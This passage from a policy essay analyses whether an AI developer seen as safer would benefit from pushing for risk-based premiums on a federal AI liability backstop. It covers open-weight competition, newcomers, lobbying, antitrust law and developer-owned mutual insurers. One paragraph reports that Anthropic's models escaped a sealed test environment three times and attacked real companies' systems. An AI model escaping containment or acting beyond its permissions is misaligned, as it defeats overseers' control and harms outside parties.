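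Andreessen Horowitz has been blunter about liability in cryptocurrency. In August 2026 its co-founder Marc Andreessen called a proposal to hold developers liable for misuse of their code a "kill shot to the industry," according to Asianet Newsable's *a16z’s Marc Andreessen Calls Proposed Developer Liability Rule In The CLARITY Act*. His colleague Chris Dixon said that open-source developers are usually unpaid and cannot afford the legal risk. That describes many people who write free software, but hardly a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

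Companies that sell closed models also signed the 2026 letter. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the original list. OpenAI joined within days, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Google as a signatory too and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by early August. If Anthropic asked for a premium that fell heavily on open-weight models, it could expect opposition from its two largest closed-model competitors as well as from the companies that would pay it.

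Meta now has interests on both sides. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, a closed model, and in August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). It could avoid much of a surcharge on open weights by keeping its strongest models closed and publishing weaker ones. Hugging Face could not do this because its business is distributing other developers' models, so it would have more reason to object.

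### A newcomer with no record

A late entrant might be as careful as the safety leader, but the government would have no evidence of it. Suppose half of all late entrants are careful, with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion loss, and half are careless, with a 0.5 percent chance. If the government could not tell them apart, it would charge each the average expected loss, $60 million a year. A careful entrant would pay three times its own expected loss of $20 million.

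Years without an accident would hardly lower a newcomer's premium, because even careless developers rarely cause a catastrophe. After five years without one, the chance that a newcomer is careful rises only from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent, and its fair premium falls from $60 million to $59.6 million. Established developers gain almost nothing from their clean records either. Any advantage in premiums would have to come from inspections of their practices, which a newcomer could also pass.

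If inspections are voluntary, careful newcomers will ask for one and careless ones won't. The agency would then have reason to treat every uninspected developer as careless and charge it $100 million a year. A careful newcomer that waited nine months for an inspection would pay $60 million more than its risk justified.

Delays like this are plausible. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article about the FRONTIER Act, warns that a shortage of qualified assessors can keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. It credits the bill's sponsors with seeing the danger, since the bill would have a congressional watchdog check every year whether there were enough assessors. A backstop could reduce the problem by charging a provisional rate and refunding the difference once an inspector approves the company.

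Newcomers would also object to paying for risks that other companies created. Suppose an accident leaves the industry owing $20 billion, which companies pay over ten years in proportion to their current revenue. A developer that enters a year later and earns 10 percent of the industry's revenue would owe $200 million a year for an accident that happened before it had a product. Charging only the companies that belonged to the pool at the time would solve this, but they would have to keep paying even as newcomers took their customers.

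Dangerous models released before the scheme began are a harder case, because their weights would remain in circulation and nobody would have paid a premium on them. If the pool covered the harm they caused, newcomers would help pay for it. Established developers could answer that newcomers also benefit from their research, much as older banks complained in the 1990s that new banks were using an insurance fund they had not helped to build. Open-weight developers could make this argument most strongly, because newcomers can build directly on the models they release.

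### When a newcomer would want a backstop

Cover could be worth more to a late entrant than to an established developer, because customers may doubt that a young company could pay for an accident. Suppose a large bank thinks a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing it a $5 billion loss. Google could pay the whole loss, but a newcomer might be able to pay only $500 million. Choosing the newcomer would add $4.5 million a year to the bank's expected uncompensated losses, so the newcomer would have to lower its price by about that much to compete. With twenty such customers, it would give up $90 million a year. A backstop that covered these losses would be worth even the $60 million premium for an unrated newcomer.

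A backstop would help a newcomer win business customers only if it covered their losses, and many of the proposals mainly address harm to the public. A backstop limited to public harm might still reassure investors, who could lose everything if a single accident bankrupted the company. Small American banks valued deposit insurance for a similar reason.

A newcomer would also like a scheme that charged its competitors but not itself. In the earlier example with three firms, the exempt one gained more than half again as much profit when the other two had to pay. Whether a newcomer was exempt would depend on how the law drew the line:

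- Revenue thresholds help newcomers, which usually spend heavily for years before they sell much.
- Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest applying the rules to companies above a certain level of annual spending on AI research or computing power. This would catch a rich newcomer much sooner.
- The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A newcomer that had spent $20 billion but sold little would escape them.
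- A threshold based on training compute helps newcomers that train efficiently. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding.

Exemptions did not win over California's startups in 2024. More than 140 companies signed a letter against SB 1047 organized by the startup investor Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Most of them had probably trained no model that came near the bill's $100 million threshold. But Andreessen Horowitz had invested in several startups that had raised well over $100 million to train models, and it expected the rules to cover more companies as computing power got cheaper. Other startups build products on models trained by others, so they have good reason to oppose anything that makes those models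 more expensive or harder to get.

Startups that rely on foreign open models would probably also oppose a risk-based premium, unless developers absorbed it. In July 2026, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 startups, describing access to these models as a matter of commercial survival. AI Central's *Cui Bono* explains that the startups depend on them because they are cheaper than paying frontier developers for each use.

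### Models the premium cannot reach

The greatest limit on the safety leader's gain is that an American premium would be hard to collect on weights published abroad. A Chinese lab can put a model online without an office, bank account or customer in the United States. SIIA and CTA (2024), trade groups for software and consumer technology companies, warned that SB 1047 would push users toward "less safe foreign models."

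How many customers would move depends partly on how good those models are. Axios reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, but later scores show a substantial gap. In September the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index of model ability. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) gives 46.3 for Xiaomi's best open model and 44 for Kimi K3, in a comparison that Xiaomi cited. Companies that need the most capable model would probably not switch to save a few percent, but those doing simpler work, such as sorting customer emails, might not notice the difference.

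Some customers have already switched to Chinese models. The German search engine Ecosia stopped using Mistral's models because they didn't meet its needs, and its chief executive said that Chinese models halved its costs and worked better overall, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. Ecosia left another open-weight developer, so competition from cheap Chinese models threatens Mistral as much as Anthropic.

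An example shows how this could hurt the safety leader. The leader and a riskier rival each sell 1,000 units a month at $60, and each unit costs $40 to provide. The government then charges the leader $2 per unit and the rival $10. The rival raises its price and loses 300 sales a month. The table shows the leader's monthly profit, depending on where those sales go.

| | Leader's sales | Profit per unit | Leader's profit |
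|---|---|---|---|
| No premiums | 1,000 | $20 | $20,000 |
| Premiums; the leader wins all 300 units | 1,300 | $18 | $23,400 |
| Premiums; an open model takes 250 and the leader wins 50 | 1,050 | $18 | $18,900 |
| As above, but the leader raises its price by $2 and loses 150 units to the open model | 900 | $20 | $18,000 |

The leader's premium is only a fifth of its rival's, so the leader would gain easily if the two were the only sellers. With the open model available, the leader has to win at least 112 of the 300 units to recover its own premium. Raising its price makes things worse, because its existing customers can switch to the open model too.

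A small premium would cause few customers to leave. In the earlier example of a $20 billion backstop, a developer's premium was about 0.06 percent of its revenue, which is too little to justify rebuilding software to avoid it. But a premium that small also gives the leader no real advantage. The leader would gain one only if its rivals paid several percent of their revenue, and at that level cheap open models would become a serious alternative for many more customers.

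The government could try to close the gap by charging American cloud companies for running foreign open models. Customers could avoid the charge by running the models themselves or using a cloud company abroad, but the charge would probably still keep many ordinary businesses from switching, which is what the safety leader would care about. It would do much less for safety, because terrorists and criminals would be the customers most willing to go elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar point in its July 2026 statement on open weights, saying that a ban on American businesses using these models would protect American developers from competition without stopping bad actors. In the statement, Amodei said such protection "has never been my goal."

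Sanctions would be harsher. Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered them against Chinese labs accused of copying American models by distillation. Sanctions could stop American cloud companies from offering a lab's models but could not remove copies people had already downloaded. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason that no American law will matter if someone abroad builds a truly dangerous system, although such a law could stop responsible people from using AI for defense.

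Anthropic instead supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Whether this rule would be neutral in practice depends largely on the test. If inspectors tested each model with its safeguards in place, an open model and a closed one could both pass. If they first removed the open model's safeguards, because its users can do the same, it might fail while the closed one passed. Developers would have the same dispute over premiums based on these tests.

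The government would also have to decide who would pay if a foreign model whose developer paid no premiums caused a catastrophe in the United States. If the backstop covered only models whose developers paid premiums, the victims would get nothing from it. If it covered every model, American developers would be insuring the public against competitors that paid nothing, and the safety leader's premium would rise as Chinese open models became more capable, even if its own models became safer.

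## What a safety leader would risk by asking for risk-based premiums

Foreign open models limit how much any premium could help the safety leader, and other arrangements might suit it better. It could do without a backstop, or ask for free or cheap cover, a cap on liability, a flat premium or an insurer that the developers own together. Asking for a risk-based premium also carries risks that a comparison of profits leaves out.

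### Ranking the leader's options

The two-firm example can rank these options by the safer firm's profit. Each sale brings an expected liability of 2 for the safer firm and 10 for its riskier rival. The table gives the safer firm's profit both when the rival expects to pay damages and builds the 10 into its costs, and when the rival expects to go bankrupt before paying and ignores the 10.

| Option | Rival expects to pay | Rival does not |
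|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 484 | 348 |
| Cap that halves both firms' expected liability | 441 | 374 |
| Free cover | 400 | 400 |
| Flat premium at half the cost of the cover (3 each) | 361 | 361 |
| Flat premium at full cost (6 each) | 324 | 324 |
| Risk-based premium (2 and 10) | 484 | 484 |
| Mutual insurer that the rival refuses to join | 484 | 348 |
| Mutual insurer with compromise premiums (4 and 8) | 400 | 400 |

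If the rival expects to pay its liability, the leader does equally well with no backstop and with a risk-based premium, and a cap or free cover makes the leader worse off. If the rival ignores its liability, the risk-based premium is easily the best for the leader, free cover comes next, and no backstop is one of the worst. A flat premium at full cost ranks last under both assumptions.

The table leaves out the fear of ruin. A leader that expected its rivals to pay might still want cover, because one accident could destroy the company.

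The second assumption is closer to the truth for losses as large as a backstop would cover. Under that assumption, the leader has more to gain than to lose by asking: it gains 136 if Congress passes a risk-based premium and loses 24 if Congress passes a flat one. Under the first assumption, it gains nothing from a risk-based premium and loses 160 from a flat one.

### What developers have asked for

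OpenAI is the only developer known to have asked for relief from catastrophic liability, by backing SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The protection covered cases where a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* explains that a developer would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would also have had to publish a safety plan.

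Under the threshold, a merely careless developer could have owed damages for a $900 million accident but nothing for a $1.1 billion one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills in other states, called the approach "pretty indefensible."

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." It supported a competing bill, SB 3261, that would have required public safety plans and made developers liable when a model seriously harmed a child.

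If Anthropic is the safer firm, the first column of the table predicts this disagreement, because a complete shield works like free cover and removes the safer firm's advantage. But Anthropic would also have opposed the bill if it thought that developers should pay for catastrophes, or if it wanted to look more responsible than OpenAI. The two companies could agree on rules that left liability alone, as when both endorsed the Illinois audit law before the legislature passed it in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

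Anthropic's own request, in September, was for an antitrust waiver. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. It would have protected the labs from collusion charges without reducing their liability to anyone their models harmed. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the labs did not need a waiver for the safety talks they were already holding, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

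Days after Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that government should not give the labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for." FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* quotes him as saying the labs were offering to slow down in return for a liability waiver. He seems to have combined Amodei's antitrust request with OpenAI's position in Illinois. At the hearing he also called for more American open-source models and warned against "regulatory capture" by the large labs.

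His view matters because the Treasury runs the federal terrorism insurance program and would be an obvious choice to run an AI backstop. Risk-based premiums fit better than a liability shield with his principle that developers should pay for the harm they cause. But he mistook an antitrust waiver for a liability waiver, and he might well make the same mistake about a backstop.

### Who has called for a backstop

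The Wall Street Journal reported that industry officials wanted a federal liability backstop, but did not name them. Public calls for a backstop have come mostly from outside the labs, including those in *Reinsuring AI* and from CSIS. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece critical of the labs, asked for licensing, safety testing, liability and "financial backstops" before AI companies sold shares to the public.

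Others suspect the labs want a backstop but won't say so. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argued on RedState that their warnings may be a first step toward government protection like that given to vaccine makers. He conceded there is "scant evidence" for this.

Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to taking a position on backstop premiums in the July 2026 report on AI insurance, which had co-authors from both companies. In it, Trout and colleagues list government backstops among several ways to handle catastrophic risk, along with catastrophe bonds and an insurer owned by frontier developers. Co-authorship doesn't commit a company to a policy, and neither company appears to have said how the government should price a backstop.

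### The leader's rating could fall

A company that asks government to charge unsafe developers more is betting that it will continue to look safe. In July 2026, Anthropic had reason to doubt that it would. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar incidents. Daalder writes in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic's models had escaped a sealed test environment three times and attacked the systems of real companies. If Anthropic had been asking for risk-based premiums, its rivals would have cited that disclosure against it.

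Suppose an agency initially charges the safer firm 2 and its rival 10, but might swap the premiums after an incident. A swap would cut the safer firm's profit from 484 to 196. If its rival ignores liability, the safer firm does better with free cover than with risk-based premiums once the chance of a swap exceeds 29 percent, and better even with no backstop once it exceeds 47 percent. A 29 percent chance is plausible, because a premium law might last for decades and a lead in safety might last for only one generation of models.

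The leader could ask the government to adjust premiums slowly, which would soften the effect of one bad incident but also let a careless rival underpay for longer.

### Asking in public invites the capture charge

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption made "all of my alarm bells go off." He thought they wanted barriers to entry. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver."

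Asking for risk-based premiums would provoke more suspicion than asking for disclosure rules, because the developer would openly be asking for its competitors to pay more. Critics would also ask who does the rating. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, argues that a developer that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. Helping to write a premium formula would give the developer similar influence over a competitor's costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Rivals would probably reject a premium based on ratings from a firm that the leader pays.

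The leader could answer by letting an agency choose the raters, exempting startups and accepting a formula that also accounts for size. Each concession would make the leader's request more believable but reduce what the leader gained.

Anthropic also wants other measures from Congress, including outside evaluators and a power to block dangerous models. It could lose these too if a fight over premiums persuaded legislators that its safety proposals were commercially motivated. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that the company is already accused of regulatory capture because it supports regulation. With a backstop of about $20 billion, the safety leader would be taking this risk for a premium gap of about 0.03 percent of revenue.

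### Splitting the industry

In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an adviser to the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body warns that current calls for AI regulation will fail unless all the big companies support them. A safety leader that asked for risk-based premiums would make that support harder to get.

If the riskier firm ignores its liability, it earns 427 with no backstop, 400 with free cover and 196 with a risk-based premium. It would have little reason to fight free cover, which costs it 27. It would fight a risk-based premium, which costs it 231, and could afford to spend more on that fight than the 136 the leader stood to gain. So the leader must choose between a small gain that is easier to win and a larger one that is harder to win. If free cover had a 30 percent chance of becoming law, a risk-based premium would need at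 least an 11 percent chance to be the better request.

Bessent's testimony suggests that the chance of free cover is much lower than 30 percent, which favors asking for risk-based premiums. But if asking for them splits the industry, the leader might still get neither free nor risk-based cover.

The labs already disagree about proposals that would cost them less than risk-based premiums. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with the other two over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. OpenAI supports the federal framework proposed by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, while Anthropic wrote its own draft. Legislators have found it easier to advance a measure that no lab would have to pay for, a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about dangerous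 AI behavior and foreign theft. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed it, and a source told Bloomberg that it had gone into the annual defense bill.

A company can get a law passed without its whole industry's support. Philip Morris got its tobacco law despite strong opposition from its competitors, but that took nine years, and the company sold about half the cigarettes in the country. No AI developer is that dominant.

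### Lobbying for a law and agreeing in private

American antitrust law would let a safety leader ask Congress for premiums that hurt its rivals. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies may lobby together for a law even if they mean to harm competitors. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, did not forbid railroads from campaigning for laws that would restrict truckers. The doctrine doesn't protect shams, such as baseless lawsuits filed only to run up a competitor's costs.

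Under the 1965 *Pennington* decision, the miners' union and the large coal producers could lawfully lobby the government together for a higher minimum wage, but the union could lose its antitrust protection if it had agreed with those producers to impose a wage on their smaller competitors. Similarly, Anthropic and Google could ask Congress together for a premium that fell heavily on a third developer, but they could not safely agree between themselves to impose one.

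Private standards fall closer to the second situation. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association and voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Local governments routinely turned that code into law, but the Court still refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying. A leader that pushed a private standards body to rate open-weight models as high-risk might not be protected either.

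An agreement to slow development would be even riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that courts can condemn some agreements to limit output without considering their justification. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Officials are more relaxed about labs sharing safety information. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which suggests a 2014 policy statement on cyber threats as a model. That statement covered technical information, so it wouldn't settle whether competitors could agree on release dates or on what each should pay.

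### An insurer that the developers own

In September 2026, Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani proposed a private alternative in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage frontier AI, and that most cases end in settlements that reveal little about what went wrong. They want frontier developers to form a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research.

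All three work for AIUC, which Kvist co-founded after working at Anthropic. They have a commercial interest in the idea because AIUC might sell its services to such an insurer. The idea is much older than AIUC, though. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites a Philadelphia fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, which encouraged its members to build in brick. Mutual clubs of shipowners provide liability cover for most of the world's shipping tonnage.

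Like shared residual liability, a mutual makes developers pay for one another's accidents, which gives them a reason to inspect one another. But in a mutual, members agree in advance on standards and prices, and can expel a member that ignores them.

In a longer article, Trout argues for a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, that would cover only catastrophic losses for a few major developers, because competing insurers might try to win business by setting premiums too low. He would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, since it would be paying premiums to itself. He doesn't expect such a mutual to form unless government makes insurance compulsory.

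Unlike a federal premium, a mutual could let a safety leader see its rivals' incident reports, vote on the standards and avoid asking Congress to charge anyone. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes the labs as hostages of one another, since one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. American nuclear operators had the same fear after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect each member's plants, and the Los Angeles Times article credits it with improving safety and economic performance.

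But the rivals would vote too, and with one vote each, four riskier members could outvote the leader and choose flatter premiums. In the two-firm example, a compromise at 4 and 8 leaves the leader with 400, the same as it would have with free cover. Shared research would help the others catch up, and a review of the leader's incidents would show competitors how the leader works. Nuclear operators could be more open because they mostly didn't compete for the same customers, whereas AI developers do and guard their methods closely.

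A rival that ignores its liability has no reason to join the mutual, and if it stays out, the leader's profit is 348, the same as with no backstop. The mutual would then consist of the developers that least needed discipline. Compulsory membership would solve this, but the leader would have to go back to Congress for it. The mutual could also run into trouble with antitrust law. A 1945 federal statute exempts much of the insurance business where states regulate it, but it doesn't protect boycotts. If no developer could operate without cover, a mutual that refused to cover a competitor might look very much like a boycott.

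The mutual's funds would also run out quickly. An accident big enough to use up a $20 billion pool would probably scare investors away from every developer, just when the mutual needed its members to pay. The mutual could provide the industry layer of a backstop but couldn't replace the government layer above it.

A leader that mainly wanted to raise its rivals' prices would therefore gain less from a mutual than from a risk-based premium set by law, while one that mainly feared a rival's accident would gain more, because it could inspect the rival and insist on changes. But a premium on a $20 billion backstop would barely affect prices, so the mutual looks like the better first move for both kinds of leader. The labs are already moving toward this kind of cooperation, though not specifically on insurance. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*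 cites a report that the three companies are working on an industry standards body, and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff it would have to happen without the government leading. That report doesn't mention insurance.

### Who else might ask for risk-based prices

The leader may not need to ask, because insurers have their own reasons to want premiums that reflect risk. They would cover the first losses under most backstop proposals, so they would benefit if the government's charge pushed developers to be careful. They would also object to a federal premium so low that it undercut their own policies. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that car insurers fund crash-safety ratings because they pay when the ratings are wrong, and argues that compulsory liability insurance would create the same incentive in AI. But insurers could also profit from a cheap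 backstop that covered the worst losses for them. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Aon Calls For National AI Regulation Framework* (2025) reports that the broker Aon, testifying to American lawmakers in July 2025, asked for clear liability rules and a workable insurance market, but it doesn't mention backstop premiums.

Taxpayers would lose most from cheap cover, but they are too numerous and scattered to lobby against it, so officials would have to act for them. The FDIC did this for deposit insurance, and Bessent's warning against a "blank check" suggests that the Treasury might do the same for AI. Legislators who had just voted for a backstop would also want to show that developers, rather than the public, were paying for it. Risk-based premiums would help them answer the complaint that careful companies were subsidizing reckless ones.

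A safety leader could let others ask for risk-based premiums. If the Treasury then proposed them and invited comments, as agencies usually do when they write rules, the leader could argue for careful inspections and a wide gap between the best and worst ratings. It would be much less open to the charge of regulatory capture, because it would be answering a question the government had asked. But it would have had no say in whether to create a backstop at all, the decision that matters most to a leader whose rivals expect to pay for their own accidents.
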